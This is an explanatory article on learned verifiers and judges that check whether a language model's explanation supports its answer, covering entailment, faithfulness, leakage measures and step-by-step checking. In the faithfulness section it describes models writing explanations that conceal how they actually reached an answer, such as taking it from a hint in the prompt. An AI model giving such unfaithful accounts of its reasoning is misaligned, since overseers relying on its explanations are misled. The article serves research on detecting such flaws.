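# Learned verifiers that check whether a model's explanation supports its answer

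## What does it mean to say that an explanation supports an answer?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually give reasons with their answers. Someone who asks whether a lease permits subletting, for example, gets a yes or no and a few sentences of explanation. A learned verifier is a second model that takes in the question, the explanation and the answer, and judges whether the explanation supports the answer. Its developers train it on examples of good and bad explanations. Some verifiers return a yes or no, some return a score between 0 and 1, and others work through the explanation and report the first step that fails.

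The answering model gives both the answer and the explanation, and the explanation may come before or after the answer. A step-by-step explanation that comes before the answer is called a chain of thought. The phrase first referred mainly to a way of prompting models, but Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use it for the way reasoning models now routinely generate a list of intermediate steps and then a final answer. Instead of specially training a verifier, developers can instruct a general-purpose model to do the verifier's job, in which case the model is called a judge.

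People want automatic checks largely because of the volume of material to be checked. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, a hostile account of the release, object that so much material will exhaust "the finite supply of human attention". Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) describes the same imbalance more calmly. It says that AI has made papers easy to produce, that they are still laborious to referee, and that many mathematicians now run their drafts through a model before posting them. Mathematicians also have proof assistants, which check a proof mechanically once someone has put it into a formal language. But most explanations are in ordinary prose, and it is unclear whether they can be checked formally. Checking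 only the answers is not enough, because a right answer can come with bad reasons.

### One question, five replies

A train leaves at 9:40 and the trip takes 85 minutes. Does it arrive before 11:00? The right answer is no, because it arrives at 11:05. Suppose an answering model gives one of these replies.

- Case A: The model writes that 85 minutes is an hour and 25 minutes, so the train arrives at 11:05, and answers no. It did in fact get its answer from this sum.
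- Case B: The model writes out the same sum, 11:05 included, and answers yes.
- Case C: The model takes 85 minutes as an hour and a half, puts the arrival at 11:10, and answers no.
- Case D: The text is word for word that of case A. But the prompt contained a note giving the answer as no, and the model took its answer from the note.
- Case E: The note is there again. The model writes that it answers no because the note said so, and this is true.

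### Entailment, everyday and strict

An explanation supports an answer when the answer follows from the explanation. Language researchers call this relation entailment and have tested programs on it for two decades. Sanyal, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Machines Better at Complex Reasoning?*, write the task as a function *f*(*p*, *h*) with two possible values, "support" and "not support", where *p* is a premise and *h* a hypothesis. A model's explanation can serve as the premise and its answer as the hypothesis. A bare "no" does not follow from anything, so for question-and-answer data they combine the question and answer into a statement, which in the train example would be "The train does not arrive before 11:00".

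The standard definition of what it means for a statement to follow from a text comes from Ido Dagan and colleagues, who developed it for a series of contests in recognising entailment. The US standards agency, NIST, later ran the contests. Under the definition in its guidelines, *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011), a text entails a hypothesis if a person reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. The reader may draw on background knowledge, but that knowledge must not establish the hypothesis by itself.

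This last condition is important for explanations. The train question already contains the departure time and the length of the trip, so anyone who can add can get to "no" without an explanation. A verifier that checked only whether the question and the explanation together make "no" likely would approve even an irrelevant explanation that adds no support for the answer.

Logicians use a stricter sense, in which a text implies a hypothesis only if the text cannot be true while the hypothesis is false. Case A does not meet this standard. A departure at 9:40 and a trip of 85 minutes do not guarantee that the station clock will show 11:05, because the train might cross into another time zone. An ordinary reader assumes that it does not, but would infer 10:05 if the explanation mentioned that clocks at the destination run an hour behind. Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Textual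 Entailment*, call the everyday relation nonmonotonic because more information can undo it. They also find it nontransitive, which is a problem for checking long explanations one step at a time, because each step may follow from the one before it in the everyday sense while the last does not follow from the first.

In other ways, the strict sense is far too permissive. Korman and colleagues point out that a text that cannot be true strictly implies everything, and that a hypothesis that cannot be false follows strictly from any text. Read literally, the statement in case C that 85 minutes is an hour and a half cannot be true, so the explanation strictly implies that the answer is no, that the answer is yes, and that El Paso is the capital of Texas. Any arithmetic error would have the same effect. A list of axioms would also count as support for every theorem that follows from them, including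 theorems nobody has yet derived.

The everyday definition also has flaws. A person who reads "Lions are dangerous" can infer "I am reading something right now", which has nothing to do with lions. Korman and colleagues revise the definition to say that a text entails a hypothesis if a typical reader would be *justified* in inferring what the hypothesis states from what the text states. This seems the better standard for a verifier. If most people got the sum in the train example wrong, their answer would be entailed under the older wording but not under the revised one. However, someone has to decide what counts as justified, and surveying readers will not settle that.

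### True steps and right answers

An explanation supports an answer if the answer follows from it, whether or not the explanation is true. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked whether California or Texas has more people. The model's explanation lists 39.53 million people for Texas and 39.24 million for California, and its answer is Texas. The figure for Texas and the answer are both wrong, but the answer follows from the figures. Jacovi and colleagues therefore had annotators label a step's logic separately from its agreement with outside evidence.

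Case C also has a false step, but its answer is still correct because the arrival time is only five minutes off and both the stated and true times fall after 11:00. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, found the same type of flaw in competition mathematics, where a model may compute *x* = −5 instead of 5 and get full marks because the question asks for |*x*|. They sorted the flaws behind one small model's right answers into six types, and this type accounted for 15 of the 131 flaws. An example of another type is reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes.

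Flawed reasoning behind correct answers is common, at least in small models. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) covers 10,734 reasoning traces from three models, and 50 to 69% of each model's correct answers came with reasoning that fell below the paper's quality threshold. The rate was highest for the model with perhaps the wordiest explanations, which leave more room for error. Mang and colleagues also found unsound reasoning in larger models, behind 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini, both OpenAI models of 2025. They had picked the 32 test questions because their small model never got one right by sound reasoning, so these figures don't show much about how often the problem arises in ordinary use.

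Checking an explanation for false steps is different from judging whether it supports the answer. In the formal version of step checking by Balcan and colleagues, the verifier receives the problem and the steps so far, and outputs "yes" if the newest step is a legitimate inference from the problem and the earlier steps, assuming those are correct. It runs once for each step. If it outputs "no" for any step, the whole explanation counts as faulty, and the error is located at that step. In case C, the verifier would stop at the hour and a half, so it would never check whether 11:10 is before 11:00.

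This definition doesn't require the steps to lead to the answer, so a chain of true but useless remarks passes. The result for case B also depends on whether the answer counts as a step. Jacovi and colleagues count it as one, so under their scheme case B fails at the last step. If the answer is not counted as a step, all the steps in case B pass, but the answer does not follow from them.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

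Support and truth are properties of the explanation's text, regardless of who wrote it or why. But many people who read a model's explanation want to know how the model came to its answer.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that produced the model's output. The field still uses this distinction. They took both terms from earlier work, and their contribution was to insist that researchers keep the two apart, since many papers conflated them or did not say which they meant. To illustrate the danger, they described a court that receives a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the model made the prediction.

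Plausibility also differs from support, because it depends on what the audience already believes. Sanyal and colleagues use a test item with the premises that sea air can cause scurvy and that scurvy is a disease. The conclusion, that scurvy is a disease caused by sea air, follows well enough, but a reader who knows about vitamin C will find the argument unconvincing. Conversely, a hurried reader may well find case C plausible.

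Cases A and D differ only in faithfulness. Their texts are identical, so no verifier that sees only the question, the explanation and the answer can tell them apart. Showing the verifier the note as well would be of limited help, since a model can have a note in front of it and still do the sum. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly argue that human readers cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because if they already understood the model, they would not need one. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects studies showing that case D occurs in practice.

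Definitions of faithfulness disagree about case E. Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it names everything that causally mattered to the model's decision and correctly describes how those factors worked together to produce it. It need not spell out every internal computation. The reasoning it describes need not be sound either, because a model can itself reason badly. By this standard case E is faithful. The earlier, 2025 version of their paper also required a faithful explanation to be "procedurally correct", and taking an answer from a note is not a correct way to answer a question about trains. The later definition is more useful, because under the earlier one a model with a bad reason could not give a faithful explanation even by admitting that reason. The instructions to the judge in *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for faithfulness, likewise allow for text that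 truthfully represents "flawed but genuine" reasoning.

Even if researchers agreed on a definition, they would still need a way to measure whether an explanation meets it. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) says that an explanation should not "lie" about the underlying mechanism, but reports no consensus on how to quantify this. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers still cannot observe the decision process directly, so they rely on proxy measures, and the results vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg had already suggested treating faithfulness as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question.

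With the answer kept apart from the steps, the five replies come out as follows.

| Case | Support | Correct steps | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: right sum, answer no | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| B: right sum, answer yes | Fail | Pass | Doubtful |
| C: false step, answer no | Pass | Fail | Pass, if the model really reckoned this way |
| D: text of A, answer from the note | Pass | Pass | Fail |
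| E: admits to using the note | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The explanation in Case B may not be faithful, because it leaves out how the model got from 11:05 to "yes". The model may have done the sum and then made a mistake when comparing the two times, or the sum may have played no part in its answer. Case E passes on its steps only because its one statement is true. It fails on support because a note in a prompt is poor evidence about a train, unless there is other evidence that the note is reliable.

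### False acceptance and false alarm

A verifier can approve a faulty explanation or step (a false acceptance, which theorists call a soundness error) or reject a good one (a false alarm, or completeness error). Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, argue that false acceptance usually does more harm, especially in law and medicine. After accepting a wrong step, a system builds on it, but after rejecting a right one, it can often just ask the answering model to try again. This holds as long as another try takes little time and compute.

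The verifier's job determines which verdicts count as errors. Rejecting case A is a false alarm whatever the job. For a verifier that checks support, approving case B is a false acceptance, but approving case C is correct. For a verifier that checks steps, approving case C is a false acceptance. Case D is awkward because even a perfect verifier of either kind would approve it.

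## How is a model trained to judge whether an explanation entails an answer?

To learn to judge support, a model needs examples of explanations that support an answer and explanations that do not. The oldest source is the data researchers built for recognising entailment, mostly pairs of short texts that people have labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. A classifier trained on these pairs can take an explanation as its premise and an answer as its hypothesis, but it performs badly on texts unlike its training data. Sanyal and colleagues tested a version of the language model RoBERTa trained on four entailment datasets. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.92 on one of the four, in which the premises are evidence from Wikipedia, but only 0.41 on RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions from school English exams.

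### Are human-written explanations good examples?

People have written explanations for the right answers to thousands of test questions, and these could serve as examples of support if the answers follow from them. Valentino, Pratt-Hartman and Freitas (2021) checked whether they do in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, using samples from three collections. WorldTree and QASC contain explanations of the answers to multiple-choice science questions, and e-SNLI contains explanations of why one sentence entails another. Annotators translated each explanation and answer into formal logic and put the argument into one of five classes.

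| Class | WorldTree | QASC | e-SNLI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, nothing redundant | 12% | 18% | 31% | 20% |
| Valid, with redundant premises | 27% | 8% | 31% | 22% |
| Invalid, but a plausible extra premise would fix it | 39% | 22% | 18% | 26% |
| Logical error | 6% | 18% | 10% | 11% |
| No discernible argument | 16% | 35% | 10% | 20% |

On average, 42% of the explanations were valid arguments. In one invalid example from QASC, the explanation for the claim that chordates are vertebrates is that both have a closed circulatory system. This doesn't support the claim, because two groups can share a trait without one being part of the other.

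The annotators applied the strict, logical sense of "follows", which fails many explanations that an ordinary reader would accept. One WorldTree explanation failed because it left out a premise few readers would miss, that if a change in a plant's environment affects a trait, then the environment affects that trait. If explanations that lacked only a plausible premise counted as support, the share of explanations that support their answers would rise from 42% to 68%. Nearly a third would probably still fail by the everyday standard.

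These figures are rough. The percentages for QASC and e-SNLI are fractions of 51, although the paper describes samples of 100, and the two annotators agreed on only 70 to 75% of the explanations they both labelled. Even so, the figures are reason enough not to assume that an explanation supports an answer just because a person wrote it to do so.

### Where the bad examples come from

Collections of this kind also contain few deliberately bad explanations, and a model trained only on good ones does not learn to reject any. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022) faced this problem in *Entailer*, a question-answering system that tries to prove each possible answer and picks the one with the best proof. Their main source of training data held only good proofs, so they had an early version of the system write proofs for the wrong answers to 1,313 multiple-choice science questions. For example,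 it wrote that a rabbit has six legs because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs.

Crowd workers then judged whether each premise was true and, separately, whether the conclusion followed. The rabbit proof has a false premise, but its conclusion follows from it, so the proof is a negative example for judging truth and a positive example for judging support. The workers' judgments produced 7,013 labelled premises and 3,391 labelled entailments.

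The finished system, Entailer, is a single model that proposes premises for a statement, scores how likely a statement is to be true, and scores how well a set of premises entails a statement. A proof's score is the product of its premise scores and its entailment score. If two premises score 0.9 and 0.8 and the entailment scores 0.95, the proof scores about 0.68. Entailer then tries to prove the premises in the same way, and keeps the longer proof only if it raises the score.

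When Entailer chose answers by their proofs, it got about 75% right on each of two test sets, much the same as when the model scored the answers directly. Tafjord and colleagues also asked six people at their institute to compare Entailer's one-step proofs with explanations from an earlier system, Macaw, for 100 questions that had been answered correctly. The readers did not know that the explanations came from different systems. They found that the conclusion clearly followed in over 70% of Entailer's proofs and 34% of Macaw's explanations.

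The paper describes Entailer's reasoning as "faithful" and "truthful", but it uses both words in unusual senses. "Faithful" means that the reasoning supports the answer, in that the answer follows from it. "Truthful" means that the model rates the premises as true when asked about them. Entailer has a better case for faithfulness in the usual sense than a system that explains its answer afterwards, because the proof scores decide which answer Entailer gives. However, a proof does not show how the model arrived at those scores.

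### From a question to a score

Entailer mostly judges proofs it generated itself. Sanyal and colleagues wanted a verifier that could also check other models' explanations. Their 2024 paper is a clear example of how to build one, although its models are now old.

In case A, the premise is the explanation that the train arrives at 11:05. A small converter model turns the question and the answer into the hypothesis, "The train does not arrive before 11:00". The prompt contains the premise, the hypothesis, and a question about whether the hypothesis is correct given the premise.

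A language model replies by assigning a probability to every word it might produce next. The verifier needs only two of these probabilities:

*s*(*p*, *h*) = *p*(Yes) / (*p*(Yes) + *p*(No))

Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.42 and "No" 0.18, with the remaining 0.40 spread over other words. The score is 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.18), or 0.70. A score above 0.5 counts as "support" and anything else as "not support". The model can produce these scores without special training. Training changes its weights so that supported statements score higher and the rest score lower.

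### Two ways to train

Sanyal and colleagues started from Flan-T5-xxl, a Google model that had already learned to follow instructions, and trained one version of it as a classifier. Each training example is a premise and a hypothesis with a label *y*, which is 1 for support and 0 for not support. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is the standard cross-entropy:

*L* = −[*y* log *s* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *s*)]

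With a score of 0.70 and natural logarithms, the loss is 0.36 if the right label is "support" and 1.20 if it is "not support". The loss grows without limit as the model becomes more confident in the wrong label.

Many wrong answers in multiple-choice tests are only somewhat worse than the right one, and this method doesn't account for that. In one question, Alex tells a very scary ghost story around a campfire, and the model has to say what Skylar will want to do next. The official answer is to run screaming, but another option, to cry, also seems quite reasonable. The cross-entropy loss pushes the score for crying towards 0, as if the story gave it no support.

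The second version of the verifier therefore learned by ranking. Each example has a premise, a hypothesis *h* and a weaker hypothesis *h*′, and the model only has to score *h* higher than *h*′ by some margin *m*. The formula printed in the paper is max(0, *s*(*h*) − *s*(*h*′) + *m*), which has a sign the wrong way round. Minimising it would teach the model to prefer the weaker hypothesis. The loss that fits the paper's description is:

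*L* = max(0, *m* − *s*(*h*) + *s*(*h*′))

If running scores 0.70, crying scores 0.55 and the margin is 0.30, the loss is 0.30 − 0.70 + 0.55 = 0.15. The loss falls to 0 once running scores 0.30 higher than crying, and neither score then needs to change. Under the printed formula, the loss would be 0.45 and would reach 0 only when crying scored 0.30 higher than running.

A weakness of a ranking loss is that it depends only on the difference between two scores. If the right hypothesis scores 0.45 and the wrong one 0.10, the loss is 0, but a verifier with a cutoff of 0.5 would reject both. In practice, the model trained with this loss still did well with that cutoff.

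The training data came from four sources: ANLI, a set of entailment problems that people wrote to trip up models; RACE; ECQA, a collection of human-written explanations for answers to everyday questions; and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each require several facts. For multiple-choice questions, the wrong options served as the weaker hypotheses. The researchers also had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, write statements that contradicted the premise, and told it to avoid words such as "not" and "never". Without this instruction, the verifier might have learned to spot negations instead of checking whether the premise entails the hypothesis.

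### How good was the trained verifier?

Three of the ten test datasets contained entailment problems, five contained questions about a passage, and two contained human-written explanations. The scores are macro-F1, which gives "support" and "not support" equal weight even when one label is much more common. Flan-T5-xxl averaged 0.71 before training, 0.77 after training as a classifier, and 0.78 after training by ranking. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, averaged 0.79.

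The advantage of ranking over classification came entirely from one dataset of questions about everyday stories, Cosmos QA, where the ranking model scored 0.83 and the classifier 0.66. On the other nine datasets, the two versions averaged the same to two decimal places, and the classifier was slightly better on all three sets of entailment problems. So ranking seems to help when wrong answers are a matter of degree, as the researchers expected, but there is little evidence that it is better in general.

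Sanyal and colleagues also compared untrained models with people on 100 items from each dataset. Three crowd workers judged each item, and their majority vote counted as the human answer. People averaged 0.73 and GPT-4 averaged 0.75. People were somewhat better when one simple step led from premise to hypothesis, but GPT-4 was much better when the item required combining several pieces of a long text. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 had this advantage because people can hold only about four things in short-term memory.

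The scores for single datasets in this comparison are weak evidence. GPT-4 scored 0.68 on the 100 items from RACE and 0.85 on the full set, a larger gap than any between GPT-4 and the human judges. The right answers were also open to dispute. On Cosmos QA, two crowd workers judging the same item agreed only about half the time, though they had five labels to choose from.

### The odd scores on ECQA

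On ECQA, which consists of human-written explanations, the crowd workers and GPT-4 both scored 0.48, and the trained verifier scored 0.48 or 0.49. These scores look alarming because they resemble random guessing.

The appendix on label balance explains that every item in the ECQA test is labeled "support" because the researchers used only the explanations for right answers. A verifier that approved everything would therefore get a perfect macro-F1 of 1.00. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, and a label's F1 is 0 if the verifier never uses that label correctly. Since no rejection can be correct on ECQA, a single rejection brings the F1 for "not support" to 0 and the macro-F1 below 0.50.

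A macro-F1 of 0.48 implies an F1 of 0.96 for "support". Since every approval is correct, a verifier with that score must have approved about 92% of the explanations, so the crowd workers and GPT-4 agreed well with the labels. RoBERTa scored 0.37, so it approved only about 59%.

Testing a verifier on ECQA can show how often it rejects good explanations, but not how often it accepts bad ones, because the dataset has no explanations labeled as bad. Even the rate of false rejections is uncertain, because the labels assume that an explanation written for a right answer supports it, and Valentino and colleagues found that assumption unreliable in other collections. Some of the 8% of explanations that the crowd workers rejected may not support their answers.

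ECQA also pulls down everyone's average. Without it, the untrained model scores 0.73, the ranked verifier 0.81 and GPT-4 0.83.

### Filtering explanations before a vote

A verifier can also improve a model's answers. One common method, self-consistency, has the model reason through the same question many times and takes the most common answer. Some of these chains of thought will not support their answers, so Sanyal and colleagues used their verifier to filter them. They sampled 40 chains of thought for each question and took the most common answer among the five that the verifier scored highest.

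They tried this with four answering models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. These are the average accuracies.

| Answering model | Plain vote | Filter without special training | Trained filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 | 58.6% | 64.2% | 67.0% |
| Codex | 59.6% | 64.4% | 68.7% |
| LaMDA | 67.2% | 71.9% | 74.1% |
| ChatGPT | 87.3% | 88.9% | 89.0% |

The trained filter added 6.6 percentage points on average, but only 1.7 for ChatGPT, the strongest of the four models. Flan-T5-xxl with no special training achieved most of this gain, adding 4.2 points on average and 1.6 for ChatGPT. One of the three sets, CommonsenseQA, also supplied the questions for ECQA, so the trained filter had already seen similar material. Its average gain was largest there, at 8.6 points, compared with 4.4 and 6.7 on the other two.

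It is also unclear why filtering helps. The obvious reason may be that it removes explanations that do not support their answers, and the paper gives examples, including an explanation that argues for a different option from the one the model chose. But the prompt asks whether the hypothesis is correct, so a verifier that can identify the right answer without the explanation could give it a high score whatever the explanation says. Such scores would violate the standard definition of entailment, but the scoring formula does not prevent them. Running the same filter with the explanations removed would show how much of the gain depends on them.

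### Right answers make poor labels

Labelling explanations by hand is slow, so developers often automate it. They have a model write many solutions to each question, mark each solution as good if its final answer is right and bad otherwise, and train a verifier on these labels. No human has to judge the reasoning. This method is sensible for training a model to pick right answers, but the verifier also learns to treat case C, which reaches the right answer by luck despite wrong arithmetic, as an example of good reasoning.

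How much this matters depends on how often right answers come with bad reasoning. Kawabata and Sugawara (2024), in *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation*, measured this for Llama-2 7B, a small model from Meta, on StrategyQA. They gave GPT-4 the relevant facts for each question and had it judge the reasoning. The model got 59% of its answers right, but GPT-4 found the reasoning valid in only 19% of those cases.

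This is close to a worst case because the questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing gets half of them right, and the model was weak even for its time. GPT-4's verdicts were also imperfect. On 100 explanations that the researchers labelled themselves, GPT-4's agreement with their labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

To test how such labels affect a verifier, Kawabata and Sugawara trained three verifiers that differed only in their good examples. The first learned from solutions with right answers, as is usual. The second learned from solutions with right answers whose reasoning GPT-4 had approved. The third learned from solutions with almost no valid reasoning, made by taking solutions with wrong answers and swapping in the right answer.

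They then gave each verifier sets of five solutions to choose from. In each set, one solution had valid reasoning and a right answer, two had invalid reasoning and a right answer, and two had invalid reasoning and a wrong answer. A verifier choosing at random would find the valid solution 20% of the time. The verifier trained on swapped answers did little better than that, the usual kind did somewhat better, and the one trained on approved reasoning did best by a clear margin. When the researchers replaced the usual examples with approved ones a tenth at a time, the verifier got steadily better at finding valid reasoning but hardly changed at finding right answers, so a developer who measured only answer accuracy would have missed the improvement.

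### Choosing better examples by tournament

GPT-4's approval is a form of outside supervision. To avoid it, the researchers developed REPS, a method in which the answering model compares its own explanations. For each question, REPS pairs off eight solutions that have the right answer. The model votes on each pair five times, with the order switched between votes, and the explanation with more votes advances to the next round. The explanation left after three rounds becomes the good example for training the verifier.

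The table shows how often the resulting verifier picked the one valid solution out of five, and how often its choice was right in an ordinary test with five fresh solutions.

| Dataset | Valid solution found, usual labels | Valid solution found, REPS | Answer right, usual labels | Answer right, REPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 38.9% | 53.1% | 52.4% | 54.8% |
| DROP (arithmetic about a passage) | 36.0% | 40.9% | 45.8% | 46.9% |
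| StrategyQA | 30.1% | 39.0% | 67.1% | 67.3% |

REPS improves the verifier but still leaves it poor. On StrategyQA, it missed the valid solution three times out of five. Part of the reason must be that a tournament always produces a winner, even when none of the explanations is sound. When the researchers collected solutions for GPT-4 to approve, they looked at up to 20 for each question and ended up with 1,318 examples from 1,603 questions. GPT-4 approved no solution for the other 18% or so of questions, and a tournament among eight solutions to one of those would probably have picked a bad explanation.

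When the tournament had more entrants and more votes, the verifier got worse and the winning explanations got longer. The model is slightly biased toward long explanations, and each extra round is another chance for this bias to determine the result. Comparing explanations in pairs still worked better on ARC-Challenge and StrategyQA than having the model score each one from 1 to 5. There was almost no difference on DROP.

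All of these methods judge an explanation as a whole. Other verifiers judge each step separately, which requires more detailed labels. Developers can also use an entailment score as a reward when they train the answering model.

### Explanations that give away the answer

Suppose the answering model in the train example had written only, "The train does not arrive before 11:00, so the answer is no." This explanation just restates the answer, which is called leakage. Since every statement entails itself, a perfect entailment verifier would approve the explanation, even though it gives no reason to believe the answer.

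Leakage can also be subtler. Tafjord and colleagues looked at 51 questions that Entailer got wrong but the same model got right when it answered directly. In a fifth of them, the fault was a proof in which one premise nearly repeated the conclusion. Valentino and colleagues likewise found that many e-SNLI explanations simply repeat what they are meant to explain.

One way to measure what an explanation contributes is to test whether it helps a second model predict the answer. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call this second model a simulator in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. It predicts the answering model's output once from the question alone and once from the question and the explanation. The gain is 1 if the explanation turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if it makes no difference.

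An explanation that states the answer would do very well on this test. The simulator therefore makes a third prediction, from the explanation alone. If this prediction is right, the explanation counts as leaking. The researchers work out the average gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and the final score, called LAS, gives the two averages equal weight:

LAS = ½ (average gain when leaking + average gain when not leaking)

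Suppose 90% of a model's explanations leak, with an average gain of 0.30, and the other 10% have an average gain of 0.02. The ordinary average is 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.272, which makes the explanations look useful. The adjusted score weights the two groups equally, so it is (0.30 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.16.

The adjustment can make a large difference. For one model that Hase and colleagues tested, the simulator used the model's explanations to predict its answers to entailment problems 99.97% of the time, but the adjusted score was only 4.3 percentage points, about the same as for human-written explanations. Using the simulator, they estimated that about 85% of human-written explanations for a set of everyday questions also leak the answer, as do about 97% of those in e-SNLI.

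Such high rates suggest that the test for leakage catches more than bare restatements of the answer. A thorough argument for an answer usually lets a reader guess the answer without seeing the question, so it counts as leaking too. Hase and colleagues accept this and say that leakage does not make an explanation bad. But in e-SNLI it leaves only 3% of explanations in the non-leaking group, and that group determines half of the score, which makes the score unstable. If every explanation leaks, the non-leaking group has no average and the score is undefined.

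The researchers also asked crowd workers to rate the quality of explanations. These ratings were only weakly related to the adjusted scores. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer, so a verifier trained on such ratings could learn to reward leakage.

### Measuring what the explanation adds

Later measures try to isolate the new information in an explanation. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, compare each explanation with an empty one that merely combines the question and answer. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, the empty explanation is that mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. They train one model to predict the answer from the empty explanation *b*, and another to predict it from *b* together with the real explanation *r*. The score is the difference in log probability that the two models give to the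 answer *y*:

REV = log *g*(*y* | *r*, *b*) − log *g*′(*y* | *b*)

The score is positive if the explanation adds something that points to the answer, zero if it adds nothing, and negative if it points elsewhere. People judged whether each of 250 explanations written by GPT-3 supported its answer, and a positive score matched their judgement 80% of the time.

REV measures how well an explanation supports an answer, not whether the answer is correct, so an explanation can score well for a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues report that chains of thought from GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA had similar average REV scores on everyday questions, 0.92 and 0.99, even though GPT-3 got 77% of the answers right and LaMDA only 59%.

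The method's design is also flawed because the empty explanation already contains the answer, so a model that reads it may have little left to learn from a good explanation. In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) show that this can distort the results, and propose a measure that instead trains the evaluating model to ignore leakage. Their example is a question about whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, with an explanation that ends, "The answer is True."

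A small model first learns to predict answers from explanations alone. It is too simple to follow an argument, so the words it relies on are likely to be the ones that give the answer away, such as "True". Another model then rewrites those words to suit each possible answer, so some copies of the explanation end with "The answer is False" even though the correct label is still "True". The evaluating model trains on all the copies, with a penalty for relying on anything that differs between them. The final score is the log probability it gives the correct answer, minus the log probability from a model given only the question.

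Jiang and colleagues tested the measures on StrategyQA with human-written explanations and three altered versions of them. A good measure should give similar scores in the first two columns and lower scores in the last two. The measures use different scales, so scores can only be compared within a row.

| Measure | Human explanation | Human explanation plus the answer | Question and answer restated | Answer alone |
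|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAS | 0.024 | Undefined | 0.131 | Undefined |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

Only RORA ranks the four versions of the explanation correctly. REV scores the bare answer highest. REV ranked all four versions sensibly on ECQA, so its failure depends on the type of question. When a question has only two possible answers, a single word can be enough to reveal the answer.

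RORA is still a crude guide to the quality of any one explanation. Its scores correlated at 0.36 with people's ratings of individual explanations, compared with 0.05 for REV. It does not check whether the explanation is true or consistent, and it seems to give higher scores to reasoning that is easy to follow. GPT-4's explanations scored 0.283, more than twice as high as the human-written ones, probably because the human-written ones only listed relevant facts and left out the reasoning. Like LAS and REV, RORA needs a model trained on many explanations for the same type of question, so it is better suited to comparing systems than to checking a single reply.

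## How are the individual steps of a long explanation checked, and how often are the checks right?

A verifier that gives a single verdict on a long explanation tends to miss errors. In *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT 100 chains of thought from each of six sets of problems. Half the chains were sound and half contained a mistake. ChatGPT approved 97% of the sound chains but caught only 7% of the faulty ones, so its overall accuracy was 52%, about what it would have got by approving every chain.

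The usual method is to check each step separately. A program splits the explanation into steps and selects the earlier statements that each step may rely on. A verifier then judges each step, and a rule combines the verdicts. Jacovi and colleagues tested four language models of the time as verifiers, comparing this method with a single verdict on the whole explanation. The models' macro-F1 ranged from 36 to 62 out of 100 with a single verdict, and from 54 to 76 when they judged the steps one at a time. GPT-3 improved the most, from 36 to 72.

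### Where does a step begin and end?

Jacovi and colleagues treated each sentence as a step. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained their answering model to put each step on a new line. The long reasoning of newer models follows no such convention. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, report that most researchers split it at blank lines, which can cut a calculation or a piece of code in two. They instead split at a blank line only if it follows the end of a sentence. They decided against having a model mark the steps because it may split the same text differently each time and may even change the wording.

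Under this rule, 1,920 solutions that one model wrote to competition problems split into 295,453 steps, or about 154 per solution. The choice of rule also affects the statistics, because cutting every step in half would roughly halve the share of faulty steps without changing the reasoning.

### Facts and inferences

Some steps in an explanation state an outside fact, and others draw a conclusion from what came before. In the train example, "the destination is in the same time zone" is an outside fact that can be looked up, while "so the train arrives at 11:05" is an inference. Jacovi and colleagues built their benchmark, REVEAL, around this difference. It contains 1,002 chains of thought, with 3,360 steps, that three models wrote in answer to 704 questions. Annotators compared the factual steps with paragraphs from Wikipedia. For the inferences, they assumed that any outside facts were true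 and judged only whether the step followed from the question and the earlier steps.

The table gives the macro-F1 of five verifiers on each kind of step. The first is a classifier trained on entailment data, and the others are general-purpose models prompted with a few worked examples.

| Verifier | Factual steps | Inferences |
|---|---|---|
| T5 classifier | 88.4 | 47.3 |
| PaLM-2-L | 85.9 | 77.6 |
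| Flan-PaLM | 85.1 | 68.6 |
| GPT-3 | 81.4 | 59.4 |
| Flan-UL2 | 65.2 | 59.4 |

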